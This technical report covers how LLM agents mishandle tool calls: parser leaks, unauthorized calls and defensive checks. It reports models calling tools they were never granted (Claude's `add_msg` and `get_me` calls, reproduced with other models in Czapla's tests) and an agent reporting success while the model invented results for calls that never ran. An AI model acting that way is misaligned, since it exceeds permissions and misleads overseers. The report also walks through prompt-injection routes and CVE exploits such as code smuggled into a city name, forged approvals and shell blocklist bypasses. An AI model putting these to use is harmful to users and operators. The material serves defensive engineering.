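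In an older thread on OpenAI's forum, *Tool Calls placed inside content*, a developer using both tools and JSON output reported that the message text in a small share of replies contained a JSON copy of an entire interface message, with a search request inside it. The interface marked these replies as having stopped normally, so a framework that relied on the stop reason would have treated them as finished answers. Another user thought that some program must have misread the replies, because models aren't given the interface's JSON. Nobody posted the raw bytes, which might have shown whether that was right.

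The same problem occurred on a larger scale with Google's Gemini. In the thread *Gemini responds with structured / JSON-like output only when Function Calling is enabled*, users reported that Gemini had started to answer in JSON when tools were available. Every answer on one user's two websites changed overnight with no change to the code, and the user moved to a competitor. Someone replying for Google blamed an unrelated infrastructure change and later said the problem was fully resolved. Another user then posted a call to `readProject` that had still arrived as plain text.

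One user in the thread saw the problem with Gemini 3 Flash but could not reproduce it with two 2.5 models. The same Gemini 3 model always failed through Google AI Studio but failed less often through Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. That difference suggests that the software around the model is at least part of the cause. In a separate thread, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reported that call arguments leaked into the text intermittently, mostly in longer conversations. These reports come from people who had a problem, so they don't show how common it is.

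### Why a valid request goes unread

The simplest cause is a missing or wrong parser. Red Hat's *Tool call parser type reference* tells operators to choose the parser that matches each model's format, and a server with the wrong parser passes on the model's markup as ordinary text. Reasoning models need two parsers, one to separate the reasoning from the answer and one to extract the call. Wilson warns that if an operator omits either, tool calls can stop working without an error message, even though the model still converses well.

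The prompt and the parser can also disagree. On 16 February, ZeroClaw's developers discovered that the system prompts for its messaging channels didn't explain how to write a call. At 02:36 they added instructions that used a tag named `invoke`. At 05:59, according to ZeroClaw's log, another developer corrected them, because the parser recognised only a tag named `tool_call`. In between, a model that followed its instructions exactly would have written calls that never ran. (The security comment from that afternoon still names the `invoke` tag.)

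Other software between the model and the dispatcher can lose a call. An early ZeroClaw component read only the text of each reply from providers such as MiniMax and discarded the structured calls that came with it. Later, a component that retried failed requests didn't pass on the information that a provider supported structured calls. ZeroClaw's *Commit graph* explains that the framework then fell back to describing tools in the prompt, and models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote their calls as text, which broke the agent's loop.

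Conflicting output formats are a fourth cause, and may explain the OpenAI case. A developer who requires JSON output from a model that also has tools is asking for JSON in both the message text and the tool calls, so the model may write a call in the message text. Majumder, in *Function calling with a response mime type*, asked Google to support this combination because Gemini's interface rejected it. The immediate error was inconvenient, but it is easier to handle than a call that occasionally ends up in the wrong field.

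Sometimes the software reads only part of a request. Wu Long's *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem* describes a bug in OpenClaw, another open-source agent, that filled a workspace with files and folders whose names were scraps of JSON. The scraps came from calls to tools for writing files and searching the web. The software mistook them for file paths and created files and folders with those names instead of running the calls properly.

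NVIDIA warns that model errors and parser errors look the same in a reply, and recommends asking the server to return every generated token with its exact bytes, which can be joined to show what the model wrote before any parser changed it. Wilson suggests a quicker test, sending one request straight to the server with a single tool attached. If the call comes back in the text field, the developer has to fix or replace the server, because changing the prompt or the framework won't help.

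### Reporting success after nothing has run

A failed tool call is worse when the agent continues as if it had worked, because the user, unlike a caller who hears markup, may not know that anything is wrong. In February 2026, ZeroClaw's developers found that some models, including xAI's Grok, wrote their calls in code blocks with labels such as `tool file_write`. The parser didn't recognise the label, so no tool ran. According to ZeroClaw's log, the agent still reported success and the model invented the results.

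When the server doesn't recognise a call, the model's request remains in the conversation, and nothing there shows that it failed unless the framework adds an error message. A result and a confirmation usually follow a call, so a model that continues this pattern may describe a file that doesn't exist. The server may also fail to stop the model after the call, so that the model writes the result itself.

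A false report of this kind is not good evidence that the model intended to deceive, because the model wrote a request and had no information that it had failed. Investigators should check the raw output for an unparsed call before drawing conclusions about a model's honesty. If there is none, and the model reported saving a file it never tried to save, a faulty parser doesn't explain the false report.

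If a framework detects text that resembles a call but can't parse it, it can send the model an error message that no tool ran and prompt it to try again. ZeroClaw's log includes attempts at this from 18 February, for calls with the right tags and malformed contents. Retrying takes an extra turn, and a quoted example of a call would trigger a confusing error message, but nothing runs by mistake. This doesn't help with formats that the framework doesn't detect, as happened with Grok's code blocks.

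### Whether to recover calls from prose

Framework developers disagree about what to do with a call that arrives as text. LiveKit's framework runs only structured calls and deliberately doesn't search the text for others. Wilson's reasons are that code to recognise every model family's syntax would be fragile and would interfere with streaming, in which the user receives a reply piece by piece. A program can't recognise a call until enough of it has arrived, and by then a voice agent may have spoken the beginning.

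Refusing also hurts developers who rent a model from a provider with a faulty parser, because they lose every call until the provider fixes it. Some frameworks do recover calls that the server never structured, although Wilson says none can.

One of them is Warlock.js, whose developers describe an optional safeguard in Warlock.js' *Recipe — Streaming Tool-Call Guard*. They say that cheap and fast models often write calls as text, while the most capable models rarely do. The safeguard works in five steps:

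1. It watches the stream for an opening brace or the start of a code block labelled `json`.
2. It holds back the text from that point, up to 4,096 bytes by default.
3. When the JSON is complete, it checks that the name matches one of the agent's tools.
4. It checks that the arguments fit that tool's schema.
5. If both checks succeed, it removes the JSON from the visible reply and runs the tool. Otherwise it releases the text.

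These checks are stricter than ZeroClaw's prose search, which accepted any name. Ordinary JSON, such as a configuration file the user requested, passes through unchanged. According to the documentation, the safeguard "never invents tool calls".

That holds only if the model never gives examples of its own tools. The documentation's illustration includes a call to `search_catalog` in a code block, and the safeguard runs it. The text would be the same whether the model was making a request or showing the user what one looks like. With the deletion sample from earlier, the name and arguments would both be valid, so the software would delete the file and remove the JSON from the middle of the explanation.

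Warlock.js' developers list other drawbacks. The stream pauses while the program inspects the JSON. A model sometimes makes a proper call and also writes it out as text. The framework removes the duplicate if the two are identical, but runs both if the arguments differ slightly. Running a search twice hardly matters, but running an email call twice could send two emails. The framework labels each recovered call so that developers can count them, and Warlock.js' developers suggest dropping a model if more than 10% of its calls need recovering.

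The parser in adk_model is much less strict. It treats a code block labelled `json` as a call if the JSON inside has a `name` field, and supplies empty arguments if there are none. Many files have this field for other reasons, such as the `package.json` file in a JavaScript project, which gives the project's name. If a user asked to see that file for a project called `my-app`, the parser would turn a complete reply into a call to a tool named `my-app` and discard any explanation after the code block. It doesn't check whether the tool exists, so the dispatcher has to.

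sparrow-providers, another library that recovers calls, tries one format after another and stops at the first that yields a call. Its developers chose this so that examples in one format don't get mixed up with a real call in another. The rule works when a reply contains both, provided that the library tries the real call's format first. When a reply contains only an example, the example is the first match.

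The dispute is partly about different situations. Let $r$ be the chance that a piece of tool-call-shaped text in a reply is a real request, $L$ the cost of losing a real request, and $H$ the harm from running text that nobody meant as one. On average, recovery is worthwhile if

$$r\,L > (1-r)\,H, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad r > \frac{H}{H+L}$$

Warlock.js' main example is a tool that suggests follow-up questions. If an unwanted suggestion is about as bad as a missing one, recovering calls from text is worthwhile when more than half of the texts that look like calls are real requests. For a tool that deletes files, an unwanted deletion might be 99 times as bad as having to ask again, so at least 99% would have to be real requests. A simulation agent whose replies contain almost no other JSON could meet that standard, but an assistant that explains its own tools could not.

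An attacker can also change $r$. A developer may measure it on ordinary conversations and find that nearly every match is real, but someone who knows the rule can send an email designed to match it. LiveKit's refusal is therefore the safer default for agents that read strangers' text, and recovery is best suited to tools that can't do much harm. Fixing the server avoids this choice, because the server still has the token numbers that a framework has lost.

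### How rare errors add up

Even a small error rate matters because an agent takes many turns. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of $q$ per turn, the chance of at least one error in $k$ turns is $1-(1-q)^k$, the same formula as for repeated attacks. At one error per 10,000 turns, an agent that runs for 5,000 turns has a chance of at least one error of $1-0.9999^{5000}$, or about 39%. Ji reports that Manus makes roughly 50 tool calls per task, and at that rate an agent makes 5,000 calls in about 100 tasks.

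| Error rate per turn | Chance of at least one error in 5,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |

The rates are only for illustration, since nobody appears to have measured how often widely used parsers run quoted text. Real errors also cluster rather than occurring independently. The Vapi assistant failed every time until its developer changed the setup, Gemini's leaks were concentrated in long conversations, and parsers will mostly run quoted calls in agents that work with logs, manuals or other agents' output. The formula therefore probably overstates the chance for a typical agent, as it did for repeated attacks.

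But clustering does not change the expected total. If 10,000 people each run an agent for 5,000 turns and the average error rate is one in 10,000 turns, a provider should expect about 5,000 errors. Most would involve harmless tools, and people can repeat a request that was lost. A deleted file or a sent email is harder to put right, so an error rate that is acceptable for looking up the weather may be far too high for an agent with shell access.

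### A parser that ran the arguments

In two releases of vLLM, text in a call could run as code and do damage before any dispatcher received it. The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, was in the parser for Qwen3-Coder, a Qwen model for programming. A parser sometimes has to convert the text of an argument into a number, a list or another data type. When this parser didn't recognise the type, it passed the text to `eval()`, a Python function that runs a string as code.

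*PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, lists three conditions for the attack: the operator had enabled tool calling, the operator had selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the argument's type was undefined or unrecognised. An attacker also needed access to the server and had to get the model to write the code as an argument. People who send requests normally supply the tool definitions too, so an attacker could leave the type undefined and ask for the call.

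Red Hat rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and called it important rather than critical because the attacker had to log in. That may understate the risk for an agent that reads web pages. If a legitimate user's agent had a tool with an undefined type, a prompt injection that led the model to write the same argument would have had the same effect, even if the attacker had no account.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the advisory to 21 August 2025. The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and its developers fixed it in 0.10.1.1. Software can convert arguments without running them as code. For instance, sparrow-providers checks whether the text is "true", "false" or a number, and otherwise keeps it as a string.

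The attack worked even if the requested tool was harmless or didn't exist. The code ran on the computer that served the model, which may belong to a different company from the agent. Even if the agent's developer had required a person to approve every call, the code would have run before the request for approval appeared.

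## Calls that run without permission, and calls that no model wrote

The vLLM flaw caused harm before any dispatcher had a call to run. In other cases the parser correctly extracts a well-formed call, but the dispatcher runs it when it should have rejected it.

### A tool that nobody offered

Czapla (2026), in *The unauthorized tool call problem*, describes an unexpected tool call in Solveit, a programming environment from the research lab Answer.AI. Any Python function there can become a tool, but the user has to grant the model access first. Czapla hadn't granted access to `add_msg`, which adds a note, but Claude 4.5 called it anyway with made-up arguments. Claude then wrote that it had added the message, and a new note appeared.

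Anthropic's interface had passed the call on like any other, and the client had run it. This was possible because the tools described to a model and the functions a client can reach are two different sets. The first set, $O$, consists of the definitions that the client sends with its request. The second, $N$, consists of every function in the client's namespace, the table where a program looks up names. A dispatcher that simply looks up the requested name $n$ follows the first of these rules, when the developer wanted the second:

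$$\text{run if } n \in N \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \text{run if } n \in O$$

The two sets are often the same, because the client builds its namespace from the list of tools. They differ when the functions already exist elsewhere, such as in a live Python session or on a remote server, and the developer connects all of them but describes only some to the model. In one of Czapla's examples, a client connected Claude Sonnet to GitHub and offered it only a tool for listing issues. Claude also called `get_me`, which returned Czapla's email address.

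Czapla expects the problem to recur as developers let models search for tools during a session. To keep the prompt cached, a developer may leave the list of definitions unchanged and announce new tools in a message. The agent then works only if the client runs calls to tools outside $O$, so the client can no longer use the list to decide which calls to refuse.

He worries most about a common defence against prompt injection, in which developers divide abilities between agents. The aim is to avoid what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a single agent that reads strangers' text, has access to private data and can send information out. But if developers divide only the lists of tools, and every client can still reach all the functions, one call to an unlisted function defeats the defence. The division is much stronger if each agent runs in a separate process that can't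 reach the other agents' functions.

### One exclamation mark

Czapla then recreated the situation using Claudette, an Answer.AI library. Its developers had by then added the missing check, so he switched it off. He offered Claude only one tool, `read_url`, but left the function `read_secret` in the namespace. The system prompt and the user's message both suggested that Claude had `read_secret` too. For models from other developers, he mostly used an invented history in which the model had already called `add_msg` successfully.

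| Model | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hints that it has `read_secret` | Called it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, plus one exclamation mark | Refused |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With the exclamation mark and a different module name | Called it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The different module name, no exclamation mark | Called it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The same as for Sonnet | Called it about half the time |
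| Gemini 3 Flash | The same as for Sonnet | Refused |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Pro | Invented history with `add_msg` | Called `add_msg` by the second request |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | The same invented history | Called `add_msg` at the first request |
| GPT-5.2 | The same invented history | Called `read_url` instead |

Opus 4.6 refused twice when Czapla told it about a hidden tool but left out the supporting hints. He writes that users should get such a refusal "virtually all the time."

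The exclamation mark is weak evidence about what causes the calls. Apart from the estimate for Haiku, Czapla mostly shows one conversation per version, and Haiku sometimes called the tool and sometimes didn't when given the same prompt. If a model calls the tool half the time, two runs of an identical prompt will differ half the time. Opus may be more consistent, but only repeated runs could show whether the punctuation made a difference. A developer who tries a few prompts and sees only refusals has learned little about whether the client is safe.

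The hints also suggested that Claude had the tool, so these calls are less strange than the original one in Solveit. They are still a fair test of the software, because a client has to handle whatever the model writes. The Gemini and Grok results fit Ji's warning that models may call tools that appear in the history but not in the current definitions.

GPT-5.2 was running with strict decoding, which prevented it from naming a tool outside the list. In one run, it called `read_url` with an empty address. In another, it fetched the same example page nine times until it ran out of calls, then wrote that these actions had nothing to do with the request. The printed history for this second run contains the user's request twice, once under the assistant's role, so the test wasn't entirely clean. Strict decoding kept the forbidden function from running, but the model still made calls that nobody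 wanted. They were harmless because the permitted tool only read web pages, but the same substitution could have caused trouble if the tool had sent email.

Czapla wants providers to check each tool name against the list in the request and blank out any that isn't on it, so that the client's lookup fails. He reported the problem to Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. His post mentions no reply, and none of the four appears to have responded publicly since. All the tested models now have successors, which may behave better, but the check takes one line of code and works however the model behaves. The client should also check the name, because it runs the function.

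### A tool offered by mistake

Checking names against the list helps only if the list is right. Microsoft (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in its open-source agent framework, Semantic Kernel. One of the framework's plugins lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in the cloud. A helper function, `DownloadFileAsync`, copies files from the sandbox to the computer where the agent runs.

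In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, this helper was marked as a tool by mistake, so the framework described it to the model, including the argument that sets where to save the file. No code checked that location, so a prompt injection could make the agent save an attacker's program in a folder whose programs Windows runs when the user signs in.

In Czapla's case, the function was in $N$ but not in $O$. Here it was in both, although no developer had meant to offer it, so a name check would have approved the call. Version 1.71.0 removed the mark and added a check on the location for developers who use the function in their own code. Microsoft writes that the model can't call the function because it can no longer see it. But Claude called `add_msg` without seeing it in its list of tools, so hiding a function prevents calls only if the dispatcher can't reach the function either. That is probably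 true in Semantic Kernel.

### CoreBreak

In all of these cases, the model wrote the call. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws that let tools run without a request from the model. trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, named after their presentation, covers products from Amazon, Google and the cloud company Vercel. The conditions for an attack differed between products.

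| Product | What an attacker needed | What the software wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | Permission to send requests to the harness | A tool call written by the sender |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) | A way to change or add events in the session history | A forged approval for a tool call |
| Vercel's packages for Codex and OpenCode | Linux, an active session with at least one tool on the host computer, and untrusted code already running in the sandbox | A request from a program that the model had not asked to run the tool |

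Amazon runs the AgentCore harness, or agent framework, for customers who send it messages. The newest message normally goes to the model, which decides what to do next. But *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that if this message contained a block formatted as a tool call, the harness could run the named tool directly. An attacker could reach only the tools the customer had configured. Amazon fixed the service by 31 July, and customers didn't have to install anything.

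The shortcut has a legitimate use. An agent may pause after the model has written a call but before the tool runs. trackr.live explains that when the agent resumes, the framework can run the waiting call without asking the model again. *Trusted Message History*, from the documentation for Strands Agents, the open-source framework underneath Amazon's service, describes this as intended behaviour in the framework's Python version. The framework treats the message history as trusted and runs a call at the end of it without calling the model. This is reasonable if only the developer's application can write to the history. If an outsider can add to it, the format provides no way to tell the outsider's call from one the model wrote before the pause.

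Strands Agents advises developers not to build the history from untrusted input. Those who must do so should remove tool calls from the end until the last message contains none, because deleting one message can leave another call at the end. Forged tool results are also dangerous because they can mislead the model about what has happened. Amazon's fix covers only its managed harness. AWS's *Security and access controls* warns customers who run their own agent code on AgentCore Runtime that they must reject or remove such tool calls themselves.

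According to the same documentation, anyone with permission to use the harness can reach its tools, so the company that deploys it is responsible for controlling access and checking the input. The flaw may therefore have given authorised senders little they didn't already have. But the authorised sender may be a company's own application, which forwards messages from the public. Customers who can send only plain text have to persuade the model to use a tool. If the application also forwards structured messages, the flaw could have let a customer choose the tool and its arguments directly.

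The flaw in Google's ADK was in a safeguard that lets a developer make a tool pause until a person or a supervising system approves the action. Google describes the flaw in NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. When an approval arrived, ADK didn't check whether the agent had the approved tool, whether that tool needed approval, or whether the approved arguments matched the original call.

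An attacker who could alter the history could therefore forge approval for a tool that the model had never called. Without a comparison of arguments, a genuine call for one action could also be followed by an approval for another. Before the fix, a record of approval did not prove that a person had agreed to the action that ran. Google rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and scored it as requiring no special privileges, although the attacker still needs a way to change the history, and the difficulty of that depends on the application. The score reflects a proof of concept rather than known attacks.

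Vercel's packages connect an application to two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. The agent works in a sandbox but can ask a relay to run tools on the host computer, which might look up passwords or deploy software. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the relay checked for requests from its own helper program by looking for the helper's path in the text of the command that had started the requesting process. Other programs could include the same path in their commands, so a malicious software package that the agent had installed in the sandbox could use the host's tools.

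The corresponding flaw in the OpenCode package is CVE-2026-64651. Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) reproduces the record, in which the description gives version 1.0.28 as fixed but the list of affected versions includes everything below 1.0.29. Both flaws scored 6.3, well below Google's, partly because an attacker must already have code running in the sandbox.

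Amazon changed its harness to reject any request with a tool call in its final message, whichever tool the call names. This closes one way of submitting a forged call. Vercel changed its relay to require evidence that the model made the request. When the software detects a call from the model, it creates a short-lived authorisation for that tool with those exact arguments, which the relay accepts only once. A program in the sandbox can copy the format of a call, but the relay will not run it without a matching authorisation.

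### When there is no model to refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and ignore instructions in tool results, but this training has no effect on a tool call that never passes through the model. Even GPT-6 Astra, which withstood nearly all the indirect injections in OpenAI's tests, can't refuse a forged call that goes straight to the dispatcher.

The same is true of other safeguards around the model. A warning in the system prompt has no effect if no model reads it, and software that monitors a model's reasoning has no reasoning to inspect. A better model would not have fixed any of the CoreBreak flaws, but a simple check in the dispatcher could have stopped a forged call even if the model resisted attacks poorly.

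The model's training still matters in the other cases. Czapla's calls happened because Claude wrote them, and a model that reliably kept to its list of tools would have prevented them even with a careless client.

### Permitted tools with dangerous arguments

A call that the model wrote, to a tool that the developer meant to offer, can still do harm through its arguments. MS-Agent, an agent framework from the Chinese AI platform ModelScope, has a shell tool that checks each command against a list of forbidden patterns before running it on the computer. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reports that attackers can get past this list, for example by encoding a command or writing it in an unusual way. An agent that summarises a document containing a prompt injection could therefore run an attacker's command with all of MS-Agent's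 access.

The flaw, CVE-2026-2256, is hard to fix completely because the tool's purpose is to run commands. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle security flaws, recommends listing allowed commands instead of forbidden ones, and isolating the agent from the rest of the computer. It notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 but had received no statement or patch by 2 March, when it published the flaw.

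In the second Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-26030, the argument was supposed to be the name of a city. Microsoft built a hotel finder to demonstrate it. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called `search_hotels` with "Paris" as the city. The framework then inserted the name into a line of Python and ran the result with `eval()`, the same function that caused the trouble in vLLM's parser:

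```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

This line checks whether a hotel's city is Paris. The quotation marks tell Python to treat the name as text, but a name can contain a quotation mark of its own. With this method, a search for the Italian city of L'Aquila would produce:

```
lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'
```

Python would treat the apostrophe as the end of the text and report an error. If an attacker put valid code after the apostrophe, Python would run it. The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent used Semantic Kernel's in-memory search with its default settings.

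The framework's developers had foreseen the danger, so their code accepted only one kind of Python expression, rejected a list of dangerous names, and removed Python's built-in functions before running the line. Microsoft's researchers got past all three defenses by putting their code inside an expression of the permitted kind, using names missing from the list, and reaching the functions they needed through Python's own objects instead of the built-ins. With a single prompt, they opened the calculator program on the computer running the agent. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

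Version 1.39.4 of the Python package reversed the approach. It allows only certain kinds of expression and certain function calls, and an expression can refer directly to only one variable, the record being searched. It also keeps a list of forbidden attributes as an extra safeguard. The new approach fails more safely because leaving an operation off the allowed list may block a harmless search, rather than let an attack through as a gap in a forbidden list might. For the hotel search, it would be simpler to compare the city as ordinary data and never turn it into code.

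Checking the argument against the tool's schema would not have helped, because the schema requires a string and the attacker's code is a string. Strict decoding has the same limitation unless the schema restricts which strings are allowed, for example by listing every city in the database.

Microsoft argues that the model was working as designed and that the fault lay in the tools. "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input," it advises. This is the right rule for tool authors, because they can't know which model a developer will connect or how well it will resist the next attack. But Microsoft's argument slightly understates the model's role. A model that ignored the injection would not have written the malicious city name, so better training would have made this attack less likely to succeed.

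### Name, origin or argument

| Case | Missing check |
|---|---|
| Claude's call to `add_msg` | Name: whether this request offered the tool |
| `DownloadFileAsync` | Argument: whether the agent may save a file in that location. The name was on the list by mistake. |
| AgentCore harness | Origin: whether the model wrote the call |
| ADK | Name and origin: whether the agent has the tool, and whether the approval matches a call in the history |
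| Vercel's packages | Origin: whether the request came from the model |
| MS-Agent | Argument: whether the command is safe to run |
| Semantic Kernel's hotel search | Argument: whether the city name contains code |

These checks can't replace one another. AgentCore limited callers to the configured tools, but callers could still write the calls themselves. Vercel's one-time authorisation confirms that the model requested that tool with those exact arguments, but it would still approve a city name containing an attacker's code if a prompt injection had led the model to write it.

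## Checks that can stand between a written call and its effect

Suppose a user asks the office assistant to summarise the latest email. In it, a stranger asks the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. Below that request is a complete call to `forward_mailbox`, written in the assistant's own format, including the tags. The assistant has this tool because the user sometimes hands a mailbox over to a colleague.

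This can go wrong in three ways. The model may copy the call into its summary, where a parser extracts it. It may obey the sentence and write a call of its own. Or faulty software may run the call from the email without involving the model, as in the CoreBreak cases. Developers can add checks at every stage between the email's arrival and the forwarding of the mailbox, but few of these checks work against all three failures.

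### Before the model reads the email

Software can present the email as a quotation, with marks around it and a label saying that a stranger wrote it. Domanskii's remedy for Koog did this with an agent's own transcript. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two common versions of this defense against prompt injection. "Spotlighting" marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model, and "sandwich prompting" repeats the user's task after the text. Other systems first pass the text through a separate model that removes suspicious instructions.

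Quoting adds only a few tokens and makes the model less likely to copy or obey the quoted text. But it relies on the model to follow the label, and Ye and colleagues found that models identify who is speaking more by style than by labels. An attacker who knows the closing mark can also put it in the email, so that the text after it appears to be outside the quotation. Software can prevent this by using a new random mark for each request.

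Fixed tests can make these defences look stronger than they are, as they do with models. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences, including filters and special prompts, against an automated attacker that revises its text after each failure. Many did much worse than on standard benchmarks.

Software can also split imitations of special tokens into ordinary text tokens, as many providers already do. This takes little compute and prevents a fake turn boundary, but the model may still follow instructions in the text or respond to the imitation. Deleting the markers would be a cruder solution, because it would also remove them from the document of a user who wanted help with a chat template.

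### While the model writes

If the software has already fetched the email, the model needs no tools to summarise it, so the developer can choose not to offer any. The model may still write a call, as the Koog case showed, so the dispatcher must also refuse to run it.

Some services reject a request if its history contains tool calls but it offers no tools, according to a code comment in a change that KnutZuidema (2026) proposed for the coding agent OpenCode. OpenCode's code therefore adds a stub tool during compaction, and its description includes an instruction not to call it. The service then accepts the request, and the stub is harmless as long as it does nothing, but the model again has a tool to call.

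Most interfaces also have a tool-choice setting that lets a developer leave the choice to the model, require a call, require a particular tool or forbid calls. How well a ban works depends on how the server enforces it. The server may omit the tool definitions, discard any calls the model writes or, as Manus does for unwanted tools, block the tokens that begin a call. Blocking the reserved marker is the strongest of these methods, but the model could still spell out the marker in ordinary tokens, and a tag-matching parser would accept it. The server should also turn off the parser for that request.

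Requiring a call would be a mistake here if the tools included `forward_mailbox`, but requiring a call to a harmless tool could work well. In a programming tutorial, Amtocsoft (2026) forces a model to make exactly one call to a tool named `extract_summary`. If a model tends to call tools when asked for prose, this gives it a safe one to call. The attacker can still influence the wording of the summary, but not which tool runs.

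A written instruction, like the ban on tool calls in Claude Code's compaction prompt, is a weaker check because the model can ignore it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Compaction* page lists as a known limitation that a model with tools occasionally calls one instead of writing the summary, which leaves the summary empty. The page suggests a similar ban, which is easy to add.

### How a grammar blocks tokens

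Strict decoding doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The server compiles the tool schemas into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens can continue a valid call. At each step, it gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature, as before, and $m_i$ is 1 if the grammar allows token $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

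Suppose the developer has offered only `read_email` and `search_mail`, and the model has begun a call and is about to write the tool's name. Without a grammar, the next token would have a 90% chance of starting `forward_mailbox`, a 6% chance of starting `read_email` and a 2% chance of starting `search_mail`. The grammar allows only the last two, so their probabilities rise to 75% and 25%. The model can no longer name `forward_mailbox`, but it has to name one of the other tools, even if neither is useful.

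The email that made forwarding likely is still in the context and also influences the arguments. If an argument can be any string, the blocked request may reappear there. Czapla gives the example `read_url('read_secret("2026")')`, where a permitted tool's address field contains the text of a forbidden call. This call is harmless because no such address exists. In the office assistant, a search for "forward mailbox" would also do no damage, but a `send_email` call could send the attacker private messages in its body.

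Strict decoding can also be slow and limit how many tools a request can include. When Czapla tried Anthropic's version with 100 tools in February 2026, the interface rejected the request because the schemas had too many optional parameters. He made every parameter required, but the request was rejected again because the interface allowed at most 20 strict tools. A request with 20 tools failed because the grammar was too large. The request worked with 15, but the grammar took about a minute to compile and replies took twice as long.

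Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, which covers newer models, still lists limits of 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters in total and 180 seconds of compilation time. Each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar. The server keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so developers with a fixed set of tools seldom wait for compilation, but an agent whose tools change during a session may wait repeatedly.

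Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the tool name is valid and the arguments fit the schema, except that a refusal or a reply that reaches the length limit may not fit the schema. A value from a fixed list may also come back with different capitalization, which matters if the program compares it with a list of approved names. The schema can't set a maximum payment, because the service doesn't support numerical limits. Anthropic doesn't accept strict mode for the toolsets Claude uses to operate a computer or browser.

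If the developer has offered `forward_mailbox`, the grammar allows the attacker's call, and strict decoding only ensures that it is formatted correctly. The developer could restrict the recipient to a list of the user's contacts, which would exclude the attacker's address, but every user would then need a different schema, which would probably have to be compiled separately.

### After the model has written a call

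Checking the tool's name against the list in the request takes almost no time. If requests for summaries offer only tools for reading mail, the check rejects `forward_mailbox` whether the model copied the call, followed instructions in the email, or didn't write the call at all. The check also leaves a record of the attempt. With strict decoding, an investigator might find only an odd search in the transcript, with no sign that the model would otherwise have named a forbidden tool.

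The name check won't stop an attacker's call to a tool listed in the request, so the framework should check the arguments as well. Schema validation is not enough, because the attacker's address is a valid email address. The framework has to compare that address with something else, such as the user's contacts or the addresses in the user's message.

When validation fails, Ronacher writes, the model usually receives an error message and tries again. Retrying is sensible for a misspelt field but risky when the call has broken a security rule. If the model receives an error that the recipient isn't a contact, it could add the attacker as a contact and repeat the call, so it is safer to stop and tell the user.

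The framework can catch calls that no model wrote by matching each call to a recorded model turn, as Vercel's one-time authorisations do. It should keep the records where users and tools can't write to them. Matching would stop faulty software from running the call in the email or rerunning last week's call.

Checking calls against the server's records doesn't prevent copying or obeying, because in both cases the model did write the call. The records also have to persist through pauses, such as a wait for approval. If a framework recovers calls from prose, the server has no record of them as calls, so the developer must either create records for them, which removes much of the protection, or give up recovery.

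### Rules set before the model reads the email

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, quotes a principle from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025): once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. One way to do this is to set the agent's permissions before it reads the text. For example, a request to summarise the latest email justifies only reading one message, so the dispatcher can block all sending, forwarding and deleting until the task is finished.

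This rule blocks the forwarding call without having to detect an attack. It would also block `send_email` when the body contains private messages, which a check of names and schemas might allow. Ma and colleagues found that some defences of this kind, which limit an agent's actions in advance, still gave protection when the attacker adapted.

The rule can only be as specific as the request. Ma and colleagues divided tasks into three groups: the user specifies the action and its details, the user specifies the action but the material supplies the details, or the material determines the action. Attacks succeeded much more often in the third group. "Summarise my latest email" gives an attacker few actions to exploit, but "Deal with my latest email" might justify replying to it, deleting it or forwarding it.

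*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user, an application or a model could write the rules. A model that writes them should see only the user's request and other trusted information, because otherwise the email could influence the rules meant to restrict it.

### How carefully people read approval requests

When rules can't settle whether a call should run, the framework can ask the user. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, predicted that this would fail because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, supported this worry only with an anecdote that even the security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing message when tired from jet lag.

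In 2026, Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reported Anthropic's finding that users approved 93% of the permission requests in Claude Code. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. As Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

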